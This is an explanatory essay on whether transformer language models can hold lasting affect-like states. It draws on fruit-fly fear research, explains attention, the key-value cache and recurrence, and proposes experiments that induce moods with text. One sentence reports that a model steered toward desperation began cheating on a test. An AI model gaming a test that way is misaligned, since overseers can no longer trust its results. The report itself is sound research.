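# Whether transformer language models can sustain affect-like states without recurrent dynamics

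## Emotion states, the persistence criterion and how a transformer writes text

A transformer language model is a program that continues text. Given a conversation, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the computation on the longer text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way.

Suppose a user pastes a ghost story into a transformer-based assistant and asks for a summary, then a title, and then advice on whether to accept a job in another city. The story has no bearing on the job, but suppose the advice is warier than it would have been after a story about a village fete, with more about what could go wrong and a firmer suggestion to stay put. This would not be surprising in a person, since a fright takes a while to wear off. It is harder to say what would wear off in the model,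 because no activity continues inside a transformer once it has produced a word. The story, however, is still part of the text from which the model computes each new word.

The question is whether a model in this position is in a lasting affect-like state. An affect-like state is an internal condition that shapes a model's output as an emotion or mood would. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that animal researchers likewise write of "fear-like" or "anxiety-like" states to show that they take no position on whether the animal consciously experiences anything.

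Part of the ghost-story case already has experimental support. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary from a Stanford neuroscience group, describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experimenters extracted patterns of internal activity for particular emotion concepts. The fear pattern grew stronger as the dose of the painkiller Tylenol in a short text rose to unsafe levels. When the experimenters artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model began to cheat on a test. Text can therefore strengthen a fear-related pattern inside a model, and an emotion-related pattern can change what the model does. Neither result shows how long the effect lasts.

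### Emotion as a state with a function

Biologists face a similar difficulty with insects, which cannot report what they feel and whose bodies and brains are very different from ours. To get around it, Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system. Stimuli or memories trigger the state, which then causes behaviour, bodily changes and changes in thinking. In humans it also causes feelings, which they do not count as part of the state. This definition is functional because it identifies a state by what it does. Anderson and Adolphs ask whether a fly has internal states with the general properties of emotions, rather than whether it has fear. They describe four such properties: scalability, valence, persistence and generalisation.

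Scalability means that the state comes in degrees, as when annoyance grows into fury. A stronger state may also produce a different behaviour, not just more of the same one. An octopus relies on camouflage when a threat is distant but jets away behind a cloud of ink when it is close. Valence means that the state is positive or negative. Darwin observed that opposite emotions tend to produce opposite postures, and Anderson and Adolphs suggest a possible example in fruit flies. Males raise both wings towards the vertical to threaten a rival and extend one wing horizontally to court a female.

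Persistence means that the state, or the behaviour that expresses it, often outlasts the stimulus. Heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormone levels can stay high for many minutes after a threat. Anderson and Adolphs consider persistence a key difference between emotional behaviour and a simple reflex.

Generalisation means that a state which began in one situation alters responses in another. In one experiment, honeybees that had been shaken vigorously responded more pessimistically to ambiguous odours, although the odours had nothing to do with the shaking. This kind of generalisation depends on persistence, because a state that vanished along with its stimulus could not affect a later situation. In a wider sense, generalisation also means that many different stimuli can lead to the same state, and that one state has many effects at once. A frightened mammal, for example, may freeze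 or flee while its heart rate and stress hormones rise and its attention shifts.

The right behaviour alone does not establish such a state. Anderson and Adolphs point out that engineers can program a robot to reproduce emotional expressions convincingly, as actors do, without giving it a central emotion state. They leave open that someone may one day build an approximation to such a state in a computer. Their test is to disturb the supposed state and see whether several of its effects change together. They model it on genetic studies of the fruit fly's daily clock, in which altering components of the clock shifted many daily rhythms in parallel, while altering a single output changed only that output. By the same reasoning, a language model that writes "I am frightened" has shown one output, and a program that has learned from human writing can easily produce a convincing one. Better evidence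 would be a single internal quantity that, when an experimenter alters it, shifts the model's tone, estimates of risk and choices together.

Not everyone accepts the definition. Many psychological theories count behaviour, bodily response and subjective experience as components of emotion, so on those theories a state without experience is at best part of an emotion. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has suggested that science would do better without the word "emotion". *Animal emotion*, a review of the competing definitions, classes this one as prescriptive because its proponents choose certain features of human emotion and define the word by them. Choosing different features changes which animals count as having emotions. The objection is fair, and it also applies to machines, since a transformer could have emotions under one definition but not another.

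The functional definition is useful here because an experimenter can check every property in it without first finding out whether the system feels anything. Other researchers have also used it. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* applies the four properties to flies wandering in an open arena, and *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* treats valence, scalability and persistence as dimensions for comparing any emotion with any other.

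### Emotion and mood

Emotions and moods are both affective states, a grouping that *The exploration of consciousness in insects* also uses. A mood lasts longer than an emotion and is less tied to one object. For example, fear of a person on the stairs is an emotion, while unease that makes someone check the locks an hour later, and then doubt a good job offer, is closer to a mood.

The four properties do not sharply separate emotions from moods. Anderson and Adolphs illustrate persistence with bodily changes that last minutes, but also with human anxiety and depression, which can affect experience, thought and behaviour for very long periods. An emotion gradually becomes a mood as it lasts longer and spreads to more situations. The distinction still matters for the ghost story, because a model could show one without the other. A rise in some fear-related pattern while the model processes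 the sentence about the stairs would be emotion-like, while wary advice about a job several turns later would be mood-like. A system with no continuing activity seems least able to produce the mood-like case.

### Fruit flies under a shadow

A fly that takes off when a hand passes over it may be acting only on reflex. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) tested whether anything else was going on. They put flies in an enclosed arena, with food in some tests and without it in others, and repeatedly passed a shadow overhead to imitate a predator. Software tracked the flies' movements. According to Vice, which interviewed Gibson, the arena was 30 millimetres across, and a test lasted about five minutes and included roughly ten shadows.

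The shadows made the flies walk faster, hop more and occasionally freeze. These responses grew with repeated shadows and persisted. Hungry flies also left their food when the shadow passed, which suggests that the state was negative and could override feeding, an activity unrelated to predators. They stayed away for a time after the shadow had gone. Gibson and colleagues also found that the flies took longer to return when more shadows had driven them away, as one would expect if each shadow added to an internal quantity that then declined slowly.

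Caltech's own account, *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions*, says the flies stayed off the food "for several seconds" before their arousal decayed and they returned. It also quotes Anderson, whose laboratory did the work, as saying that the state can influence behaviour for minutes after the threat has passed. The first figure probably describes a single return to the food, and the second the general after-effect of many shadows. Even minutes are short compared with a human mood. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* reports a similar after-effect from strong puffs of air, which raise flies' activity for about ten minutes and leave them easier to startle.

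Gibson and colleagues could reproduce the flies' responses mathematically by assuming an internal state that acts as a leaky integrator. The usual comparison is with a bucket that has a hole in it. Every shadow pours some water in, and water runs out all the time. In its simplest form the idea fits in one line:

s_t = λ·s_(t−1) + x_t

Here s_t is the level of the state at step t, x_t is 1 if a shadow passes at that step and 0 if none does, and λ is the fraction of the previous level that remains. With λ = 0.5, chosen only for easy arithmetic, one shadow brings the level to 1, and three shadows at successive steps bring it to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If a fly returns to its food once the level has dropped to 0.25 or less, it returns two steps after a single shadow and three steps after the last of three successive shadows. The model also implies that shadows add up only when they come close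 enough together, since otherwise the level falls back toward zero between them.

Gibson and colleagues write that the results "suggest" an internal state, possibly analogous to fear in mammals. They do not claim that flies feel fear, and the experiment does not show it. Gibson told Caltech that the work cannot address the question of feelings. The design is well suited to testing persistence, however, because nothing overhead resembles a predator once the paddle that cast the shadow has moved on. If the fly still stays away from its food, the cause must be a lasting change that the shadows produced in the fly.

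### How a transformer produces text

The corresponding inference for a language model depends on how the model works. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with a hundred thousand entries or more. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 600-word ghost story is about 800 tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers.

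These vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen of them or more. A layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The residual stream is this running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. In symbols, for token position i and layer l:

r_(i, l+1) = r_(i, l) + a_(i, l) + m_(i, l)

The term m comes from a small neural network that processes each position separately. The term a comes from attention, the only step that moves information between positions.

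Attention works by comparison. For position i the model computes a query vector q_i, and for position i and every position before it a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The match between the query and a key gives that position a score, and the scores become weights that add up to one:

w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_n exp(q_i·k_n / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all positions up to i. The model then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, and a further multiplication turns the total into a contribution to the residual stream. If only three tokens were in play and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A large model makes many such comparisons side by side in every layer. If the token "stairs" in the ghost story scores well while the model is composing a sentence about the job, whatever the lower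 layers have computed about "stairs" flows into that sentence.

At the top of the stack, the model uses the vector at the last position to give every token in the vocabulary a probability. The software draws one token according to these probabilities (sampling) and appends it to the text. That token enters the bottom of the stack as input, and the model computes the next one. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes through the stack. In practice, the software stores certain vectors from earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them on each pass.

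The context window is the stretch of text that a model can use when it produces the next token. A chat application joins all the turns, which are the individual messages from the user and the model, into a single sequence with markers that show who wrote each one. It gives the model the whole sequence as long as it fits in the window. The model therefore receives one long text that starts with the ghost story, word for word, and ends with the question about the job. Unlike further training, the story does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by its earlier training.

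### Recurrence and the doubt about transformers

Recurrence means that a system computes its next state from its own previous state:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here h is the state, x is the current input and f is the rule the system follows. The leaky integrator has this form, with s in place of h. Recurrent neural networks, an older design for language models, also have this form. They read a text one token at a time and carry a summary of it forward in h.

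Brains have many recurrent connections, which neuroscientists associate with persistence. Anderson and Adolphs note that many neural integrators need some form of persistent activity, in single neurons or in a circuit, and that this activity may continue after the input stops. A brain that measures the strength of a threat by adding up evidence over time might therefore produce persistence as a by-product. Neuroscience News' *How Fear Persists in the Mouse Brain*, for example, describes neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that stay active for tens of seconds after experimenters remove a rat.

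A transformer has no h of this kind. Within one pass, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text. Information from a higher layer returns to a lower one only through the token that sampling has just appended, which retains very little of it. The network does no computation between passes.

Nothing in the model fades between messages. If the user goes to lunch between asking for the title and asking about the job, the model computes the same probabilities for the first word of its answer as it would have without the break. A fly's arousal fades as seconds pass, but any fading in a transformer has to come from additional text, so it is natural to measure how long an effect lasts in tokens or turns.

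If an emotion state is a condition that a system stays in, and a transformer does not stay in any condition from one token to the next, then a transformer seems unable to sustain an emotion state. This is a serious argument, but it relies on a quick inference from how a system stores its past to what the system can do. Anderson and Adolphs define persistence as effects that outlast their stimulus, and they do not include recurrence in the definition. They think neural circuits are where emotion states are most likely to be found, but they say nobody knows at what level of organisation a brain realises them. The candidates they list are a system of chemical signals, an anatomical structure, a distributed network and a pattern of firing.

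The leaky integrator itself shows why behaviour alone may not settle the matter. Substituting the formula into itself removes the previous state from the right-hand side:

s_t = x_t + λ·x_(t−1) + λ²·x_(t−2) + …

Three shadows in a row, with λ = 0.5, give 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, as before. Two mechanical flies could compute this level in different ways. One stores a single number and updates it at each step. The other stores a list of the times at which shadows passed and recalculates the level from that list at each step. Both leave the food and return to it at the same moments, so an observer could not tell them apart without interfering. If the list were erased, the second fly would return to its food at once, while the first would stay away until its number had decayed.

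A transformer resembles the fly with the list in that it computes each new token from a record of the past. The resemblance is loose, because the transformer's record is text and it learned its rule for using that text in training. That rule may not produce anything like a fear that fades slowly, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Three requirements

The persistence criterion is the requirement that an emotion state outlast the stimulus that caused it and go on affecting behaviour. This is somewhat stricter than the framework it comes from, since Anderson and Adolphs say that emotional behaviours "often" outlast their stimuli and suggest looking for behaviours with some or all of the properties. The strictness is useful with language models, which can imitate nearly any single sign of emotion on request. Applied to a model, the criterion comes to three requirements:

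1. The effect outlasts its cause. Some turns after the ghost story, the model's output still differs from what it would have been after a neutral story.
2. The effect reaches behaviour in unrelated situations. Warier advice about a job would qualify. Frightening words in a reply about the ghost would not, because any competent reply about the ghost will contain some.
3. The continued presence of the cause does not explain the effect. Something about the model's condition does, over and above the fact that the story is still there to be read.

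The requirement about unrelated situations matters more for a language model than for an animal. Training rewards a model for continuing a text consistently, and a story that opens in a dark house is likely to stay gloomy. We should therefore expect some carry-over of tone even if the model has only picked up the document's style. This explanation becomes weaker as the later task differs more from the story in subject and form. For example, it would explain little if the story changed how the model chose between two job offers or estimated the chance of rain.

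With the flies, the same observation tests whether the effect outlasts its cause and whether the cause's presence explains it, because the shadow is gone once it stops. In a conversation, the user may have moved on and the model may have answered other questions since the event, but the words that made up the event remain in the context window, and attention can draw on them for every token of the answer about the job. An experimenter could delete those words, but that would remove the model's main record of the stimulus along with the stimulus itself, whereas taking the paddle away from a fly leaves any record the fly has of the shadow intact.

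Earlier text in the context window could be seen either as a stimulus that is still present or as a memory of one. On the first view, the story in the window is like a paddle that still hangs over the arena. A fly that kept off its food under a motionless paddle would give no evidence of persistence, since it would only be responding to what was there. On the second view, the story is like what a reader remembers after closing the book. Anderson and Adolphs allow memories as well as stimuli to trigger an emotion state, and they remark that many human emotion states, perhaps most, arise from anticipating or remembering something rather than meeting it directly. This does not mean that human fear is always a reaction to something in the room.

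## Find what a transformer can carry from one turn to the next

Whether we call the ghost story a stimulus or a memory, it can affect the job advice only through something that persists between turns. The five candidates are the visible text of the conversation, the key-value cache, reasoning text that the model wrote before its earlier answers, a summary that has replaced older turns, and a file of notes. All but the cache are text or a stand-in for text.

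The visible text is the simplest thing a transformer can carry from one turn to the next, since the software sends the earlier turns back to the model with every new message. Programmers using OpenAI's models can append the earlier messages to each request themselves, or have OpenAI store the conversation as a list of items, such as messages and tool calls, and supply it for them.

### The key-value cache

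At every layer, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector at position j by fixed matrices to produce a key k_j and a value v_j. When the model computes a later position i, attention adds up the values:

o_i = Σ_(j≤i) w_ij·v_j

Here w_ij is the attention weight, which depends on how well the query q_i matches the key k_j. The model needs q_i only once, but every later token needs k_j and v_j, so the software keeps them in the cache. If C_t is the cache at one layer after t tokens, then

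C_t = [C_(t−1) ; (k_t, v_t)]

where the semicolon means that the new pair goes on the end. In this basic form the cache only grows. A token can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, so nothing that happens afterwards alters an entry. If the user reveals two turns later that the ghost was a cat, the entries for the scene on the stairs stay exactly as they were. The correction can only affect the tokens that come after it.

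These entries take up a lot of memory. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, needs 136 kilobytes of cache per token. At that rate, an 800-token ghost story takes up roughly 110 megabytes.

Later cache entries also contain information about the story. The model attended to the story while writing the title, so the keys and values for the title's words carry some of that information. An experimenter can therefore remove the story in two ways, which may give different results. Deleting only the story's entries from the cache leaves the information in later entries intact. Deleting the story from the text and recomputing everything removes that information too, so the story's influence remains only in the words the model chose while the story was in context.

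### Why the text fixes the whole state

A token's initial vector depends only on the token and its position. The first layer uses fixed weights to compute its output from these vectors, and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it. The keys and values at each layer are computed from the vectors at that layer. Anyone with the weights and the complete token sequence can therefore rebuild the whole cache.

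Qasim and colleagues gave a proof of this and also tested it. They ran six models, with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, with and without the cache, always choosing the most probable next token. Each model produced the same output both ways over 30 tokens. These models are small by current standards and 30 tokens is a short run, but the argument from the architecture does not depend on size. It assumes that the computer does the arithmetic in the same order both times, since a different order can change the rounding.

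Some layers, however, use a sliding window, so their attention reaches back only a limited distance. In these layers, Qasim and colleagues could rebuild the values exactly, but to rebuild the keys they also needed each token's position within the window, which holds no information about the text's meaning. More importantly for persistence, Gemma 3-4B has sliding windows in 29 of its 34 layers, so once the story is far enough back, only the other five layers can attend to it directly.

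In an unsteered transformer, the complete text determines the model's state. This is true even when tokens are sampled randomly, because each sampled token becomes part of the text. It is not true under steering, which adds activity to the model that is not recorded in the text. If someone copied an unsteered conversation, token for token, into fresh copies of the same model, every copy would be in the same state as the original, although none of them had taken part in the conversation.

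A transformer can still have a state. The final state of a recurrent network also follows from its starting state and its inputs, and the arousal level in the leaky-integrator model of the fly follows from the times of the shadows. But a recurrent network can discard its inputs and continue from h alone, while a transformer needs either the text or a cache with an entry for every token.

### Reasoning text that may disappear

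The complete text can be longer than the conversation the user sees, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning enters the context window like any other text. Suppose a model writes several sentences about how unsettling the figure on the stairs is before it chooses a title. Those sentences can influence the title, but whether they can also influence the job advice depends on the software.

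According to Anthropic's programming guide *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models in both lines keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Older Opus and Sonnet models keep only the current turn's reasoning. Once the user sends a new message, they process the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there". Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the fear and desperation experiments that Luo Lab summarised, is one of these older models.

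Other developers have made similar choices. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which the visible messages carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not. It does advise programmers to keep the reasoning produced around tool calls. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers its open-weight models, tells developers to drop earlier reasoning in later turns, after the model has given a final answer.

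A turn can be long, however. Anthropic counts the whole sequence as one turn when a model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor, and continues with the result. An agent that makes fifty tool calls may keep all of its reasoning throughout, even on a model that discards it at the next user message. An effect carried in the reasoning text could therefore last for hours and then stop at that message.

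Experimenters can test what carries the wariness by comparing runs that discard the model's earlier reasoning with runs that keep it. If the job advice is still wary without the reasoning, the wariness must have come through the visible text. If the advice is wary only when the reasoning stays, the reasoning probably carried it. The visible conversation is a poor guide to this, because Anthropic shows users at most a summary of the reasoning.

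Experimenters may also be unable to delete the ghost story and keep the reasoning that the model wrote after reading it. On Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic checks whether earlier parts of the conversation have changed since the model wrote each block of reasoning. If they have, the software either rejects the request or drops the affected reasoning. The check is meant to stop people from replaying reasoning under different instructions, and it applies by default to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

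### Summaries and memory files

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, software can compact it by replacing older turns with something shorter. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a system in which Claude summarizes the older turns, while the most recent ones can stay word for word. In the simplest version, the next request contains only the summary and the user's new message. None of the earlier reasoning remains, and Anthropic writes that the model "thinks afresh on the compacted conversation".

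In an example from xAI's *Advanced API Usage*, a summary reduces 12,000 tokens of conversation to 800, and the software drops 45 messages. What a summary keeps depends partly on its purpose. The default prompt in Inspect, testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), instructs the model to record the task, the current state, important discoveries and next steps. Such a summary might say that the user asked for a title for a ghost story, but it would probably leave out the footsteps overhead. If the job advice were still wary afterwards, the cause would have to be the mention of the story or gloomy wording in the summary.

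When OpenAI compacts a conversation, it returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. It says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is not meant for people to interpret. An outside experimenter therefore cannot tell whether the item preserves any of the story's tone, so conversations compacted this way are poorly suited to testing persistence.

Software can also remove particular items. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that replaces the oldest tool results, such as the contents of files, with a placeholder. If the model had read the ghost story from a file, this setting could remove the story but leave the model's remarks about it.

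A memory file can last longer than any of these. It is an ordinary text file that the model writes to and that software later puts back into the context window. Inspect can warn a model to save material to memory before compaction removes it. *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, a personal blog post by finisky, reports that a background process in Anthropic's coding assistant updates a file of notes during a session, and that the program uses these notes when it needs a summary. If a note says "user is easily upset, tread carefully", it could affect the model's behaviour long after the conversation that prompted it. The model would be reacting to a sentence in a file, much as a person might act on a diary entry after forgetting the circumstances.

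### How text in the window loses influence

The story can also lose influence while every word of it remains in the window. Attention weights add up to one, so each token competes with all the others. Suppose one token in the story scores 7 points above every other token, and the others all tie. Since e^7 is about 1,097, its weight among n tokens is

w = e^7 / (e^7 + n − 1)

That gives a weight of 0.52 among 1,000 tokens, 0.10 among 10,000, and about 0.001 among a million. The weight drops if the user pastes in a long employment contract, but elapsed time alone doesn't change it. Researchers call this drop dilution or dispersion.

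The example is a special case of a formula in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), which allows for several high-scoring tokens. Among 1,000 tokens, three with the same lead would together get 0.77 of the weight. Several frightening moments would therefore get more weight than one, though each adds less than the last. The formula also implies that a token's lead must grow with the logarithm of the context length to keep the same weight. At 10,000 tokens, it would need a lead of about 9.3 instead of 7.

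Real attention scores are not exactly tied, but measurements show the same general pattern. *LaPA²* (2025) measured the share of attention that went to a fixed opening passage as a model generated text. The share fell roughly as C/(t + D), where t is the number of tokens generated and C and D are constants. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes to the same dispersion of attention the failure of models to find the right document as a collection grows.

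*FocuSFT* (2026) describes a U-shaped bias, in which tokens at the beginning and end of the context get more attention whether or not they are relevant. A ghost story that opens a conversation may therefore keep more influence than the same story in the middle. The very first tokens also act as attention sinks, which receive attention when no other tokens match well. In one multi-turn sample of 4,096 tokens, a conventionally trained model gave only 13.5 per cent of its attention to the content of the context. A training method designed to counter the problem raised this to 41.4 per cent.

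The weight of 0.10 comes from a single comparison, and a large model makes many comparisons in each layer, some of which may give the story far more weight, so the story need not supply a tenth of the answer. Later text takes some attention away from the story, but it may also pass on the same mood, for example if the model gave the story a gloomy title.

Designers can reduce dilution. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* tests two methods: multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, and keeping only a shortlist of documents before the model answers. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces the usual weighting with one that can hold a high-scoring token's weight steady however long the text becomes. Information can also be lost between layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*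 (2026) explains that the residual stream can grow as each layer adds to it, so an early layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of what later layers read. This can weaken information from far back in the text, which usually enters at an early layer.

### The limit set by depth

A transformer can hold information over any distance in its window, but it cannot keep revising that information, because information moves up a layer each time it moves from one position to another. Attention in layer l reads the vectors that earlier positions had on entering that layer and writes its result into the current position's vector for layer l + 1.

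If the vector for "stairs" contains some measure of threat when it enters layer 10, a token 50,000 positions later can read it in one step, just as a nearby token can. But if the model has to update that measure at every event in the story, each update takes another layer. The first event produces a value at layer 10, the second reads that value and writes a revised one at layer 11, and so on. In a model with 60 layers, the revisions reach the top after about 50 events. The last value can affect the next token, but no later position can read and revise it. The model can carry it further only by putting it into words, because the sampled token re-enters at the first layer.

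A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector used to choose it contains thousands of numbers. So when a model writes "this is getting tense", the words convey a rough version of whatever it had computed.

A recurrent network does not have this limit. It writes each new state to the place where it read the old one, so it can revise the state at every token, however long the text. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) showed the difference on small tasks in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. In one task, an agent stepped forward or turned left or right on a grid, and the network had to work out the agent's final location after 100 random actions. A standard transformer was right 68 per cent of the time. A modified version, in which the lowest layers could read the highest-level results from earlier tokens, was always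 right.

Another task was to follow a computer program of 100 statements that changed the values of variables, sometimes depending on their current values. With three variables, a four-layer transformer reached 33.7 per cent accuracy, and doubling its layers raised this only to 47.4 per cent. An LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, reached 82.8 per cent with three variables but only 32.1 per cent with five, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its having to store all the values in a single vector. The modified transformer reached 99.1 per cent with three variables and 92.6 per cent with five. All of these networks were tiny compared with a current assistant, so the results show what kind of task runs into the limit, but not how soon a large model would reach it. A network can also sometimes find a shortcut instead of going through the steps one by one.

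How much this limits an affect-like state depends on what the state has to do. A leaky integrator doesn't have to be revised step by step, because its level is a weighted sum of past events, as its unrolled formula showed, and one layer of attention can closely approximate that sum in a single step. A state that affects its own growth is harder. Suppose a mild criticism counts double when tension is already high, and the new tension then affects how much the next remark counts. The tension after 100 remarks depends on 100 nested steps. Human moods seem to work partly like this, since an irritable person takes offence more easily and becomes more irritable. A transformer could approximate such a mood over a limited number of steps, or continue it by writing down the mood's current state.

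### Whether generation is already recurrence

Some researchers argue that transformers are recurrent networks after all. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, start from the cache. At each step, a layer takes the current token's vector and the old cache, and it produces a new vector and a new cache. If H_t stands for the cache, this has the recurrent form:

x_t^(l+1), H_t^l = f(x_t^l, H_(t−1)^l)

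An ordinary recurrent network has one state vector, while a transformer's H has a row for every token so far. Oren and colleagues therefore describe a transformer as a recurrent network with an unbounded number of states. They add that the argument also applies to software that does not use a cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes generation the same way and notes that a standard model updates this state only by appending to it.

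Oren and colleagues also tried limiting the number of entries in the cache, dropping the one with the lowest attention score whenever the cache was full. Models predicted the text of books and summarised almost as well with an eighth to a quarter of the usual cache. They needed about half of it to answer questions about details in long documents. In story writing, GPT-4 preferred the full model's story in 47 per cent of comparisons when the limited model kept 256 entries, but in only 6 per cent when it kept 1,024. So a transformer often behaves as though its memory were bounded, and most of the ghost story's entries might be dispensable. We cannot tell from these tasks whether the entries that carry its mood would be among them.

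Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, took a different route. They replaced the exponential in the attention formula with a product of two transformed vectors, φ(q)·φ(k). The query then factors out of the sum, and the model no longer needs a list of keys and values. It can keep a running total:

S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t)·v_tᵀ

A second total, of the φ(k_t) alone, keeps the weights properly scaled. Both totals stay the same size however long the text becomes. This design, called linear attention, is a recurrent network in the ordinary sense. Katharopoulos and colleagues say that any transformer of this kind can in theory be written in the same form, even with the usual exponential. They also point out that the exponential would need a φ with infinitely many dimensions, which no computer can store, so a standard transformer can't keep a fixed-size running total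 in practice.

The equation in Oren and colleagues' argument is correct, but it is a weak condition. A ship's log also has the form h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t), since each day's log is the previous day's log plus a new entry. So does the mechanical fly that keeps a list of shadows. People who doubt that a transformer can sustain a state usually mean that nothing in it continues to change under its own influence, and an append-only list does not provide that kind of change. Fan and colleagues make this point about the architecture, noting that no part of a standard transformer ever reads its own output.

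Generated text is a better candidate because the model's output becomes its input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) suggests that a model can use each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". According to the review of the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), almost all known results place transformers without intermediate steps inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its size may grow moderately with the input. With unlimited intermediate steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program. In the proofs, the transformer typically writes the state of the imitated machine into its own text and reads it back at each step.

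*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* finds that a chain of steps adds little power if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on tasks that have to proceed in order if it grows in proportion to that length. One such task is tracking five objects through repeated rearrangements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can do this with a number of steps proportional to the input's length, although most theorists believe the task lies outside TC⁰.

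These theorems show that, with some choice of weights, a transformer can revise a state indefinitely by writing text, provided that the state fits into that text. An example would be an assistant whose replies grow slightly more anxious each time, partly because it is reading its own anxious replies. The state would be in the text, where anyone can edit it. Whether such a loop settles is a question about attractors. The theorems do not show that a trained assistant keeps track of a mood this way.

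### Models with a recurrent state

The doubt about transformers does not apply in the same way to every current language model. Linear attention and the related state-space models carry a fixed-size state from token to token. Many versions also make the old state shrink a little at each step:

S_t = λ·S_(t−1) + φ(k_t)·v_tᵀ

This is the leaky integrator again, with a table of numbers instead of a single level. If λ were 0.999, any token's contribution would halve about every 690 tokens, regardless of what those tokens were about. In practice, the models learn λ, and it can vary with the text and between parts of the state. As in a standard transformer, a token's contribution can fade only as new tokens arrive.

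One reason to build such models is to save memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that at a million tokens the cache of most models takes up more memory than the weights, and that linear attention removes this memory burden. But a fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a long text, so designers often build hybrids. Qwen3-Next from Alibaba and Kimi Linear from Moonshot AI, both released in 2025, use roughly three layers with a recurrent state for every layer of full attention.

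Looped transformers run the same group of layers several times on each token, so they are recurrent through depth rather than through the text. This gives a state more chances to change before the model outputs a word. A basic looped model still relies on a cache to carry information from one token to the next.

| Design | What passes from token to token | What can happen to it | Why an old event loses influence |
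|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Keys and values for every token | New entries join the list | Other text competes for attention |
| Linear attention | A running total of fixed size | New material adds to the total | Other material accumulates in the total |
| Linear attention with decay, state-space models | A running total of fixed size | The total shrinks and new material adds to it | Decay at each token, plus new material |
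| Looped transformer | Keys and values for every token | New entries join the list, after more computation per token | Other text competes for attention |
| Hybrid | Both a list and a running total | Depends on the layer | Depends on the layer |

In its simple form, the decaying state fades without needing a growing cache, but a single layer of this type does not let the current mood change how the next event affects it. The update multiplies the old state by a factor that depends on the input and then adds a new term, so it unrolls into a weighted sum, as the fly's arousal does. An LSTM does let the current mood change the effect of the next event, because the old state influences what the network takes from each new input.

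The difference matters in practice when someone deletes the record of the ghost story. A purely recurrent model could lose the text and still be influenced by the story through its state, until later tokens gradually removed that influence. The fly behaves the same way once the paddle has gone. In a hybrid, the full-attention layers would also have had direct access to the story. To find out whether those layers or the recurrent state had made the advice wary, an experimenter would have to clear the layers' cache and leave the recurrent state alone.

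## Induce a mood with text and measure behaviour later

An experimenter can test whether a ghost story makes a model's later job advice warier by running the same conversation many times, half with the ghost story and half with a dull text in its place, and comparing the advice. Repeating the comparison with parts of the conversation deleted shows which parts any difference depends on.

The inducing text should evoke an emotion without naming it or telling the model how to feel. The control text should be neutral and equally long, so that dilution is the same in both sets. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) compared 300-word accounts of traumatic experiences with a 300-word text about two-chamber legislatures. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) matches its texts more closely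 by adding one emotional sentence before or after an unchanged question, so the correct answer stays the same. The experimenter needs several texts of each kind, since any one frightening story may have peculiarities unrelated to fear.

The filler turns come after the text and are worded the same whichever text came first. For example, the user might ask for a pancake recipe and then for help with a spreadsheet. The number of filler turns should vary, perhaps from zero to ten. A difference in behaviour with no filler shows that the text has an effect, and the longer conversations show how quickly that effect fades. Some runs should have a few long filler turns and others many short ones, because dilution depends on the number of tokens.

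The test task has to be unrelated to the text and leave room for judgement. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that emotional openings, even when strongly worded, rarely changed models' accuracy by much. Results varied most on socially grounded tasks and a few hard reasoning tasks, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. An arithmetic test would therefore probably miss a mood. Better tasks would be choosing between a secure job and a risky one, or estimating the chance that a project will fail.

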